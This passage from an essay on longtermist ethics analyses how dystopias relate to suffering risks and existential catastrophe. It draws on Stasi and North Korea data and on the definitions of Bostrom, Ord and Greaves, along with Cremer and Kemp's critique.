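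One future can involve a greater loss of welfare than another but less suffering, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a life scored at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, that a free and flourishing life scores +80, a contented life in the World State +30, and a life of torture −90. If ten billion people live under the World State when they could have flourished, humanity loses 500 billion units of welfare. If a billion people are in torture chambers when they could have flourished, it loses 170 billion. The World State is nearly three times as bad in terms of welfare lost, even though it contains no suffering and the torture chambers contain an immense amount.

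Not every positive harm is suffering. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for people may also think that being deceived is bad for them, and worse than mere ignorance. The same could hold for servitude and degradation. Shelly Kagan, in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014), complained that philosophers have said a great deal about what makes lives go well and very little about what makes them go badly. If deception is bad in itself, then the lives of Huxley's citizens contain something bad as well as lacking goods, and might fall below zero even though the citizens feel fine. In that case their world would be worse than an empty one, but it would not be a suffering catastrophe, because the harm would be something other than suffering.

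People who write about the long-term future sometimes confuse a loss of flourishing with an s-risk. One online essay gave, as an example of an s-risk, a totalitarian government that seizes the world and permanently curtails human flourishing. A reader objected that people who work on s-risks don't treat a lost opportunity as equivalent to something plainly bad. The reader explained that they worry about malevolent rulers because totalitarian governments tend to be willing and able to torture people on a large scale. Other writers worry about a milder totalitarianism, in which everyone has a reasonable quality of life but nobody can change the system or leave it. The reader added that political freedom and the quality of day-to-day experience are not necessarily the same thing. The essayist accepted the correction.

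The definitions all refer to suffering, as the reader said, but the example may fit them better than the reader thought. People often dislike having no control over their lives, so a world of comfortable captives would probably contain boredom, resentment and worry. These are mild kinds of suffering, but there would be a great deal of it if the regime spread across the galaxy.

### Can small frustrations add up?

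A hypothetical regime rules 10³⁰ people, ten billion in each of Shulman's 10²⁰ star systems. Everybody is well fed and safe, but spends one hour a week frustrated at being unfree. If this frustration is a thousandth as intense as torture, and suffering simply adds up, the regime produces as much suffering every year as 6 × 10²⁴ years of torture. That is about two trillion times the total number of years that all humans have lived so far. If the frustration were a thousand times milder, it would still be equivalent to about two billion times as many years of torture as humans have lived.

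Like the headaches in Shulman's near-utopia, this is an s-risk on the definition Althaus and Gloor first used, which set no minimum severity. Daniel's definition excludes it. He roughly indicated what he meant by "severe" when he said that s-risks are about as severe as factory farming, with a larger scope, and an hour of frustration a week is far less severe than factory farming.

The relative definition does not require severe suffering either, and whether a future meets it depends on what else might happen. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the same 10³⁰ people will live in constant torture, the expected suffering from that possibility alone is 10²⁸ person-years of torture per year. The frustrated galaxy would produce less than a thousandth of this and would hardly count as significant. If the chance of such a future is one in a billion, the frustrated galaxy would be by far the larger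 source of expected suffering.

An old dispute underlies the definitions, about whether mild harms to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to a few. Aggregationists think they can. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defended the view that enough mild headaches are worse than one death, and pointed out that most people accept something similar when they drive. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but almost everyone thinks the inconvenience to millions of drivers is relevant to whether a country should adopt one.

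Aggregationists also argue by small steps. A thousand people each suffering for a year would surely be worse than one person in agony for a year, if their pain were only slightly less intense. It would be worse again if a million people had a pain slightly less intense than that. After enough steps, an enormous number of people each have only a mild frustration. If each situation is worse than the one before, and if "worse than" carries over from step to step, then these mild frustrations are together worse than the year of agony. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or the assumption that "worse than" carries over.

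The main difficulty is that the conclusion is hard to believe. The argument works equally well if it starts with a billion people in agony, so it implies that someone who could either free a whole planet from torture or spare the people of a sufficiently populous galaxy an hour of annoyance a week should choose the galaxy, even though no one there would be more than slightly better off. The calculation also depends on the claim that frustration is a thousandth, or a millionth, as bad as torture, and nobody has a method for measuring that ratio. An aggregationist can reply that human intuition cannot grasp numbers like 10³⁰ and is therefore unreliable here. That may be true, but it is also a reason to distrust intuitions about the small steps, since most of them involve enormous numbers too.

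Magnus Vinding and Simon Knutsson have defended the other answer, which gives suffering above a certain intensity lexical priority over anything milder. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Vinding argues that extreme suffering, meaning suffering a person finds unbearable, has a moral urgency that mild discomfort never acquires, however many people feel it. If a million people each have an itch, each can put up with their own, and nobody has to bear the sum. On this view, the galaxy of mild frustration is less bad than a single torture chamber, even if the galaxy were a billion times larger.

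On this view, a sequence of pains from agony to annoyance must include two that the sufferer could barely tell apart, one above the threshold and the other below. The view then seems to imply that one person having the first pain is worse than a trillion people having the second. Knutsson replies in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (2021) that words like "worse" may be vague, as "heap" is. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. If statements can be partly true, each step in the argument might be almost true while the conclusion is false. This removes the appearance of a contradiction, but it gives little help to someone choosing between treating one patient just above the vague region and a million just below it.

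"S-risk" can be defined without settling the moral dispute. An aggregationist could believe that mild frustrations add up without limit and still agree to reserve the term for severe suffering, because the two problems call for different remedies. Removing torture chambers from a society is a different task from making its people less bored. Daniel's definition makes this distinction and keeps the term closer to what most people fear when they hear it, but its boundary is vague. The relative definition avoids that vagueness only by leaving readers to resolve the dispute about aggregation.

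### Surveillance in East Germany

How severely people suffer under a repressive government is partly an empirical matter. East Germany is a useful example because its rulers preferred quiet methods. In the 1980s the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together roughly one person in 75. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on their colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi used what it learned to imprison some opponents, but it also spread damaging rumours about people, kept their children out of university and blocked their promotions. One account compares the constant sense of its presence to a "scratching T-shirt", which suggests mild, permanent frustration.

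To measure the lasting damage, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used differences in the density of informers between counties. Active informers made up between 0.12 and 1.03 per cent of a county's population, with an average of 0.38. Because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor, the economists compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to recruit, whereas the central government in Berlin made almost all other policy, so these neighbours should have differed in little except the amount of spying. The economists also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, to filter out anything peculiar to the county itself. They found no sign that the density of spying was related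 to voter turnout, unemployment or extremist voting in the same places before the Second World War.

They then followed people who had lived in these counties in 1989, using a household survey that ran until 2010. They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in spying density, which is about 0.14 percentage points, or more than a third of the average. People from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers a tenth of a standard deviation less and were 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote. They earned 84 euros a month less, were less likely to start a business, and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, or at most three or four months over twenty years. The 2021 journal version of *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* reports losses of the same kinds.

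These harms are real, and they lasted for two decades after the Stasi had gone. But Lichter and colleagues did not set out to measure suffering, and most of the harms they found are missing goods: trust that people never formed and businesses they never started. Their design also can't measure the total harm the Stasi did, because even the least watched county had informers, so they could only compare heavier with lighter surveillance. The difference in surveillance at the borders was also modest. Neighbouring counties differed by 0.15 percentage points on average if a district border ran between them and by 0.12 if it did not.

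Surveys of life satisfaction address the question more directly. In June 1990, a few months before reunification, East Germans rated their satisfaction with their lives at an average of 6.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany* (Easterlin and Plagnol, 2008). West Germans averaged about 0.7 points higher. A year later, when East Germans had gained free elections, a free press and the right to travel, their average had fallen by more than half a point. It did not return to 6.51 until 1999. Easterlin and Plagnol attribute the fall to the collapse of the East German economy, whose output in 1991 was 68 per cent of its 1989 level.

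People who had lived in a police state might not have answered honestly. Easterlin and Plagnol think this had little effect, because the same people rated the availability of goods and the state of the environment barely above 3, while they gave childcare and work, which the socialist state guaranteed, more than 7. They also find little sign that relief at the end of the regime inflated the answers. If it had, life satisfaction should have been well below its 1990 level in 1999, when people were as satisfied with their incomes as they had been in 1990, but it was only slightly below.

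The timing is a more serious limitation. The interviews took place seven months after the Berlin Wall fell, so nobody was answering under Stasi surveillance. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Easterlin (2014a)* lists an average of 6.57 under socialism and 6.55 under capitalism, but the survey only began in East Germany in 1990, so its figure for socialism must also date from the regime's last months. Researchers did survey people under communist rule in Hungary and in Tambov, a region of Russia. In 1981, 71 per cent of Hungarians and 76 per cent of people in Tambov said they were satisfied with their lives. The Hungarian figure had fallen to 56 per cent by 1990, and the Tambov figure to 25 per cent by 1995. Fear may have distorted the 1981 answers, but hardly enough to explain a fall of about fifty points in Tambov.

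The surveys suggest that most people in these countries did not experience their lives as terrible, and that losing a job or a steady income can hurt more than gaining political freedom helps. They don't show that repression was harmless. An average of 6.59 could come from a society in which everybody is mildly discontented, but also from one in which most people are comfortable and the small minority imprisoned by the regime suffers extremely. The scale also has no marked point at which a life becomes bad rather than disappointing.

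### Hunger and prison camps in North Korea

North Korea combines surveillance with violence on a far larger scale than East Germany did in the 1980s, and the violence causes severe suffering. The fullest account is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014). The government refused to let the commission into the country, so its members relied on more than 80 witnesses and experts at public hearings, over 240 confidential interviews and satellite images. They estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. They described deliberate starvation, forced labour, torture, rape, forced abortion and infanticide there, and believed that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died in such camps over five decades.

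The news site Rappler, which reported the findings, put the country's population at 24 million, so political prisoners made up between 0.33 and 0.5 per cent of the population. This excludes inmates of ordinary prisons, many of whom are effectively political prisoners. The UN Human Rights Council's investigators also found starvation and torture in those prisons.

More recent evidence does not suggest that conditions have improved much. *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 314 people who had left the country. The office concluded that at least four political prison camps were still operating, but said that information about them was very limited and gave no new count of prisoners. Guards in ordinary detention have apparently become slightly less violent, and the authorities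 now imprison whole families less often for one member's offence. But at least six new laws since 2015 have extended the death penalty, and interviewees reported that people had died of hunger between 2021 and 2023. Presenting the findings, OHCHR's Elizabeth Throssell said that the overall situation had not improved in a decade and had in many instances become worse.

North Koreans outside the prison camps also suffer. More than 40 per cent of the country's 24 million people are undernourished. That is about 9.6 million people, or 80 to 120 times the number of political prisoners in the 2014 estimate. For the two groups to suffer equally in total, a year in a camp would have to involve around a hundred times as much suffering as a year of hunger outside. An aggregationist would probably conclude that hunger accounts for the larger part of the country's suffering. Someone who counts only severe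 suffering has to decide how much of that hunger is severe, though it clearly is for a family that is starving to death.

If the imaginary tyranny that rules ten billion people for 1,000 years kept the same proportion of its subjects in camps as North Korea does, between 33 and 50 million people would be in them at any time. Over the whole period, prisoners would spend 3 to 5 × 10¹⁰ person-years in the camps, which is between 1 and 2 per cent of the years that all humans have lived. Counting only the prisoners, rather than all the tyranny's subjects, cuts the number of person-years by a factor of 200 to 300. Including famine victims and inmates of ordinary prisons would raise the number, but a regime could be as brutal as North Korea's and still inflict its worst suffering on a small part of the population.

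### From past regimes to future ones

Neither country is a reliable guide to what a permanent or worldwide tyranny would be like. Both governments had rivals abroad, and some of their subjects escaped. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. People under a world government would have no other country to flee to and no richer neighbour to envy. The government might ease its repression because nothing threatened it, or do as it pleased because nobody could interfere.

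Better technology could also make a dystopia either less violent or more so. The Stasi's methods suggest that a government which knows enough about its subjects can control them without much open violence, and a ruler who could shape people's desires as thoroughly as Huxley's Controllers do would need even less. But in North Korea, according to OHCHR, surveillance technology has helped make the state's control the most absolute in decades, and the authorities now punish people more harshly for watching foreign films than they used to, sometimes by public execution. Closer surveillance has also made it harder for people to bribe their way out of trouble, as they often could before.

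The evidence is also limited in a way that more interviews would not fix, because every government so far has ruled humans whom it could not redesign and who died within a few decades. No government has been able to make a whole population content with servitude or keep a prisoner in pain for a thousand years. If a future regime could do either, the average severity of suffering under it might fall far outside the range that East Germans or North Koreans have experienced.

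## When a dystopia is an existential catastrophe

A dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody in it suffers, because what matters is how much value humanity permanently loses. If Huxley's World State lasted until the last human died, its citizens might stay contented, but nobody would ever again pursue free science, raise a child or choose a way of life. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: extinction, where no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, where humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives, but in a terrible form "with little or no value". A society can have little value compared with what might have been without being terrible to live in, and most of the difficult cases are of this kind.

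### Dystopia in Bostrom's classes

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's term for beings with far greater capacities than humans have now. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

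Bostrom lists a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the shrieks. He imagines a stable, intolerant world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group could found such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. But he lists *Brave New World* among the crunches because its stable world government stops technological progress. Which of the two classes a regime belongs to depends on how far technology advances, regardless of how cruel the regime is.

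Bostrom admits that nobody can identify the shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thinks some futures would qualify on most reasonable views. In one of his examples, much of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that people alive today get to live in it. A delay of eighty years would then be a shriek, even if the transition eventually went smoothly, because nearly everyone now alive would have died first. Bostrom leaves open whether this view is right, but if it is, a world tyranny that held back medicine for eighty years and then collapsed could be an existential catastrophe.

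His 2013 paper replaced these classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new classes depend on technological maturity, which is roughly the highest level of economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Dystopias can fall into three of the four classes:

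| Dystopia | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| A world government halts technological progress for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| A tyranny reaches technological maturity and uses it for one narrow creed | Shriek | Flawed realisation |
| A free and technologically mature civilisation slowly decays into permanent tyranny | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |

The same ruling party, with the same police and prisons, could appear in any row, depending on when it took power and what it did about technology. Bostrom's classes describe how humanity loses its potential, and a reader can learn very little from them about the lives of the people who remain.

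### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord instead divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The encyclopaedia entry *Dystopia* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, explains the division with examples.

An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill anyone who stopped the shocks or refused to join in the killing. They would be free if they all stopped at once, but they have no safe way to arrange it, so the system can last without a dictator. A more ordinary case is a world that uses up its resources because each person gains by consuming more, whatever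 the others do. Alexander's society also involves a great deal of severe pain, so a large enough version would be a suffering catastrophe too.

An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example, and the EA Forum entry suggests that North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale.

Most people living in a *desired* dystopia want it. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of worlds in which humans never recognise some key harm or injustice, lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Huxley's World State is another example, since its technicians have taught nearly everyone to like it. A desired dystopia could be very stable, because hardly anyone would try to leave it. People are also most likely to disagree about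 whether this kind of dystopia is bad, since its inhabitants would deny that anything was wrong.

The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as "a civilization devoid of most value", which is much broader than the ordinary meaning. If everyone from now on lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, a classical utilitarian, who judges a world by its total happiness, might call this a dystopia because a world designed to produce the best possible experiences would contain far more happiness. Hardly anyone else would use the word for a society whose people are free, healthy and content. It is clearer to say that such a future may be an existential catastrophe without being a dystopia.

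Ord writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, merely locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may have fixed a catastrophic outcome for the rest of the child's life.

### Value, expected value and potential

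Whether a comfortable but stunted future is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe depends on how one measures the loss. Greaves compares three measures: the value humanity actually loses, the value it can expect to lose, and its lost potential.

On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She specifies a painless extinction so that the horror of dying isn't counted. The measure can include animals and other beings whose welfare depends on what humans do, but it leaves out the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet.

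Nobody could apply this definition with certainty until the future was over. If a dictatorship took over the world and looked permanent, there would always be some chance that it would soon fall. If it did, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, even though people would naturally have called it one at the time.

The definition also covers some events that seem harmless. Greaves imagines helping a stranger across the road. The delay slightly changes when people meet and have children, so different people are born, and a century later one of them sets up a permanent world tyranny. Helping the stranger then counts as an existential catastrophe, because it brought about the loss. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the tyranny, because the day a dictator takes power may bring little more than a change of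 government, and nearly all the loss comes in the ages that follow.

Greaves therefore prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, again a probability-weighted average. EV(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is what it would be if some event C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. C is an existential catastrophe if:

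EV(now) − EV(C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(X)]

The left side is the value lost through the event, and the bracket on the right is the value that would be lost through extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if the first loss is more than a large fraction, α, of the second. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She does not regard this looseness as a defect, since the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

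This definition gives the right result in the case of the helpful pedestrian. Nobody has any reason to think that helping a stranger makes a tyranny more likely than refusing would, so helping does not reduce expected value, whatever happens a century later.

Bostrom and Ord write of lost potential instead, and Greaves considers what they could mean by it. If potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could destroy it, because even after extinction an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation might put every atom of humanity back in place. Potential might instead be how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best possible course. But a permanent dictatorship is terrible partly because nobody expects humanity to follow that course, so this definition leaves out the danger that the concept should capture. Greaves finds a third definition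 workable. It takes account of how likely the better futures are, which makes potential the same as expected value.

### A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

Greaves's main example against the "best possible future" reading is a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so potential in that sense has hardly fallen. But it would be strange if such a small chance of escape stopped the takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

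To apply the expected-value definition to this case, suppose that extinction is worth 0 and that the expected future before the takeover was worth 100. If the regime lasts, the future is worth 5, and if humanity overthrows it and fully recovers, the future is worth 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The takeover has removed about 94 per cent of the future's expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if α is 90 per cent.

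Now suppose that the regime is milder and a future under it is worth 40. With the same chance of escape, the expected value is 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 100, or 40.6, so the loss is about 59 per cent. This takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. The table adds some other combinations:

| Value if the regime lasts | Chance of full recovery | Expected value | Loss | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | At α = 90%? |
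|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5.95 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 14.5 | 86% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 50% | 52.5 | 48% | No | No |
| 40 | 1% | 40.6 | 59% | Yes | No |
| −20 | 1% | −18.8 | 119% | Yes | Yes |

The last regime is worse than extinction, so the loss is greater than the entire value of the future humanity could have had. A future full of torture might belong in that row, although how far its value falls below zero depends on how much weight suffering should have relative to happiness.

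Ord leaves his threshold vague but requires that humanity lose most of its potential and have hardly any left. The regime worth 40 meets the first condition but arguably not the second. The guide by Convergence Analysis proposes referring to the destruction of the "vast majority" of potential, which also suggests a high α. It uses the term "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting changes that fall short of this, and adds that they may still be important.

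Under this definition, whether the World State is an existential catastrophe depends heavily on population. Earlier, a flourishing life scored +80 and a contented life under the Controllers scored +30. If the same number of people would have lived either way, the World State therefore loses 62.5 per cent of the value, which is an existential catastrophe only at the lower threshold. But suppose that the World State keeps ten billion people on Earth, and that humanity would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance of settling the 10²⁰ star systems in Shulman's example. The expected population without the World State would then be about 10¹⁸ times larger. Anyone who adds up welfare across all lives would conclude that, however happy its citizens are, the World State loses almost all of the value.

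A free and happy society that permanently gave up space travel would also lose practically everything by this calculation, so the castes, conditioning and soma have almost no effect on the result. A dystopia can therefore be an existential catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with what makes it a dystopia.

If people overthrew the dictatorship, the expected value of the future would rise from 5.95 to 100. Greaves suggests calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", a term that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Historians could then say that the takeover was worth almost any effort to prevent, given what people knew at the time, and that its effects turned out far milder than anyone had reason to expect.

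### A catastrophe that nobody recognises

People may live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it. In Greaves's example *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

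The example shows why EV(C) needs an exact definition. Suppose that, on the public's evidence, there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent and the future is worth 5, and a 90 per cent chance that the regime will soon fall and the future is worth 100. If the public then found proof that the regime was permanent, the expected value would drop from 90.5 to 5. *Conditioning* means updating the probabilities as one would on learning that an event has happened. If EV(C) is calculated by conditioning, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe, because it lowers the expected value by about 94 per cent.

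This seems wrong, because the discovery is only bad news about something that has already happened. Greaves grants that one could accept the result, since it would not lead anyone to waste effort on preventing the discovery. But she prefers to calculate EV(C) by *counterfactual imaging*, which means working out what would follow if the event happened. Finding evidence of permanence would not make the regime any more permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent and the expected value stays at 90.5.

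Under this method, whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how it is described. On the public's evidence, "a dictatorship takes over the world" lowers the expected value from 100 to 90.5, which is far too small a drop to count. "A dictatorship takes over the world and nobody can ever remove it" lowers it to 5, which does count. The inner circle know that the regime is permanent, so for them the event is an existential catastrophe under either description.

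Greaves also considers replacing probabilities based on evidence with objective chances, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads. The chance that the secret regime will last is close to 1 from the start, regardless of what anyone knows, so the catastrophe happens at the takeover. But objective chances depend on the level of description. A physicist who knew the state of every particle might give the regime a different chance of lasting than a political scientist who knew only its institutions. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities to avoid this complication, but she does not think the choice is clear.

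Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem. If a regime became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known it since, people's expectations in 2023 already account for it. Supposing that it happened doesn't lower those expectations, so the takeover appears not to be a catastrophe. Greaves answers that we can judge a past event by the evidence available before it happened.

A slow decline into tyranny is harder to classify. Suppose humanity loses its freedom in five steps, each of which removes 43 per cent of the remaining expected value. That value falls from 100 to 57, then 32, 19, 11 and 6. No single step reaches even the lower threshold, although together they remove as much value as the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape. The definition gives the right answer only if the whole decline counts as one event. Convergence Analysis argues that the term should cover such cases,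 since humanity could lose its potential slowly or without noticing. That is especially likely in a desired dystopia, where nobody is trying to get out and so no inner circle has to keep a secret.

### Regional and temporary tyrannies

Most tyrannies, however terrible for the people who live under them, destroy far too little of the future's value to count as existential catastrophes. North Korea has about 0.3 per cent of the world's people. Even if its government lasted as long as the human species, always ruled the same share of people and made their lives worth nothing, the direct loss would be about 0.3 per cent of the future's value. A world tyranny that lasted 1,000 years and then collapsed would take up 0.1 per cent of a million-year future.

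A regional or temporary tyranny could still be an existential catastrophe because of its consequences. If a new dictatorship in one country had a 60 per cent chance of growing into a permanent world regime with only 5 per cent of the value otherwise expected, its founding would reduce the expected value of the future by 57 per cent. Ord calls events that make an existential catastrophe more likely "risk factors", as distinct from direct risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that nobody understands societies well enough to separate the two neatly, or to know which disasters will change humanity's course. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say how close any twentieth-century dictatorship came to doing so.

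A temporary dystopia can destroy most of the future's expected value if humanity is unlikely to last long. On the Stern Review's assumption, humanity has 1,000 years left on average, and about 63 per cent of those expected years fall within the next 1,000. A world tyranny that lasted for those 1,000 years and made life worth nothing would therefore eliminate about 63 per cent of the future's expected value. That loss passes the lower threshold, even though humanity would be free afterwards if it survived.

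Greaves uses a more extreme example, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, to show why one might want to require permanence. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who are tortured throughout their lives. They outnumber everyone who can be expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If the tortured lives are worth −150 in total and the rest of the future is still worth 100, the sadist has caused a greater loss of value than extinction would have, so this counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula.

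Greaves's preferred definition requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value, which excludes this case on one reading of "permanent". On that reading, a loss is permanent only if the future remains much worse from the standpoint of every later time. Someone in 2201 still has the whole of an ordinary future to look forward to, so the torture does not qualify, and neither does the thousand-year tyranny. On the other reading, the loss is judged from before the torture and is permanent, since it will always be true that the sadist destroyed most of what people could then expect.

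The permanence condition has to allow for the dictatorship with a small chance of escape. If people overthrow that regime, the loss was not permanent, so again nobody can know whether a catastrophe has occurred until the regime has either fallen or outlasted humanity. One way to avoid this problem is to judge permanence in advance as well, counting a loss as permanent if it will very probably last.

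Greaves defends the permanence condition on practical grounds. The dangers that worry researchers involve a future that stays bad, and she regards a vast but brief spike of misery as unrealistic. Excluding such spikes focuses attention on the important cases but complicates the definition. More seriously, a concept meant to pick out the worst possible events then omits the catastrophe that the sadist's victims suffer, which could be worse than extinction. The term "s-risk" covers this case, which under the permanence condition is a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. Daniel's extended grid is therefore wrong to place every s-risk inside the existential region.

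### Whose values decide

All these calculations require a number for how good each future is, and Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers have based their numbers on a narrow set of moral views. They call the field's dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming posthuman. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible total well-being, including that of extra people who might come to exist. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. They concede that a view's unpopularity doesn't make it false, but think it risky to use one unrepresentative view to define what counts as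 a threat to everybody.

Their most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years but make no major technological progress. On Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Many people would find it absurd to put the two in the same category. Someone who values freedom, virtue or equality might even consider the first future a triumph.

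Cremer and Kemp think that definitions that leave "value" or "potential" open, as Ord's does, only hide this problem. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future it wants. But dystopias are among the risks to be reduced beforehand, and "we must define what is morally valuable to identify what is dystopian", so humanity would have to answer part of the question before it began to reflect.

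The choice of values can also affect how much freedom people are asked to give up for safety. In a later paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom considered whether ubiquitous surveillance and policing might be necessary to prevent someone from destroying civilisation with a new technology. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Whether the protection is worth that danger depends on how bad one thinks a lasting police state would be compared with extinction.

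They recommend separating the ethics from the science. Philosophers and the public would debate how bad extinction is and which forms of society are good or bad, while scientists would study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are and what contributes to them. This would also make estimates easier to interpret. Journalists have often reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century as the chance of extinction, although it also includes collapses and dystopias that people would survive.

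Greaves replies to demands for a value-free definition that people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, so it is natural for the concept to be evaluative. The only purely descriptive definitions she finds cover only premature extinction, and so leave out permanent tyranny. Calling a society a dystopia is also a value judgement, because it means that the society is gravely bad. A researcher can describe a world with one ruling party and no means of removing it, and estimate the chance of such a world, without making any moral claim, but calling that world a catastrophe requires one.

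Greaves suggests keeping the concept evaluative and using it to choose which possible events, such as AI making a regime permanent, deserve separate, more neutral study. This is much like the division of labour that Cremer and Kemp want. But their complaint about hidden values still stands, because accepting that a concept is evaluative does not settle whose evaluation should count. An author who calls a future an existential catastrophe can at least state the values behind the claim.

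Cremer and Kemp think most people agree that extinction is bad but agree less about other futures. Greaves points out that even premature extinction is controversial, because some people give great weight to suffering and others think humans do more harm than good to other species. She expects many of these people to accept that an oppressive and permanent world regime would be a catastrophe.

Their view also creates a technical problem for her formula. If the expected future is worth −20 and extinction is worth 0, the bracketed term on the right is negative, so even an event that changes nothing passes the test. Greaves says that anyone who does not think extinction is enormously bad will need a different benchmark, but she does not specify one.

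Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers could start by identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on an ideal future. These would surely include a permanent regime that kept most people hungry, frightened and imprisoned. Huxley's World State would be more controversial, since a hedonist could defend it, and the billion years of equality without technological progress probably would not be included.

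## Astronomical suffering inside a flourishing civilisation

A future can contain astronomical suffering while its citizens are free, rich and happy, because the beings who suffer need not be citizens. They might be computer programs that do the society's work, or animals on planets that people have settled. Such a future is a suffering catastrophe, but its citizens would not call it a dystopia, and moral views differ on whether it is an existential catastrophe.

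### Suffering outside the citizenry

In his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel suggests that suffering might guide the actions of "worker" subprograms, much as pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. He was describing a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but Baumann points out that "suffering subroutines", parts of programs that can suffer, might also be useful to a human civilisation. If each of ten billion citizens relied on a thousand such programs at a time, the programs would live through 10¹³ years of experience every calendar year, about three times as many years as all humans have lived so far. Whether any program can feel is unsettled, and the citizens might sincerely believe that theirs can't. DiGiovanni calls s-risks of this kind "incidental", because the suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing a large-scale goal.

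Baumann also gives the example of spreading wild animals to other planets, which requires neither AI nor digital minds. Suppose settlers stock each of a million planets with as many wild vertebrates as live on Earth. If Earth's numbers have stayed roughly constant for 500 million years, the new planets would together match that entire history of vertebrate life within 500 years and reach a hundred times as much within 50,000. The settlers might do this out of love for nature, and their own lives might be excellent.

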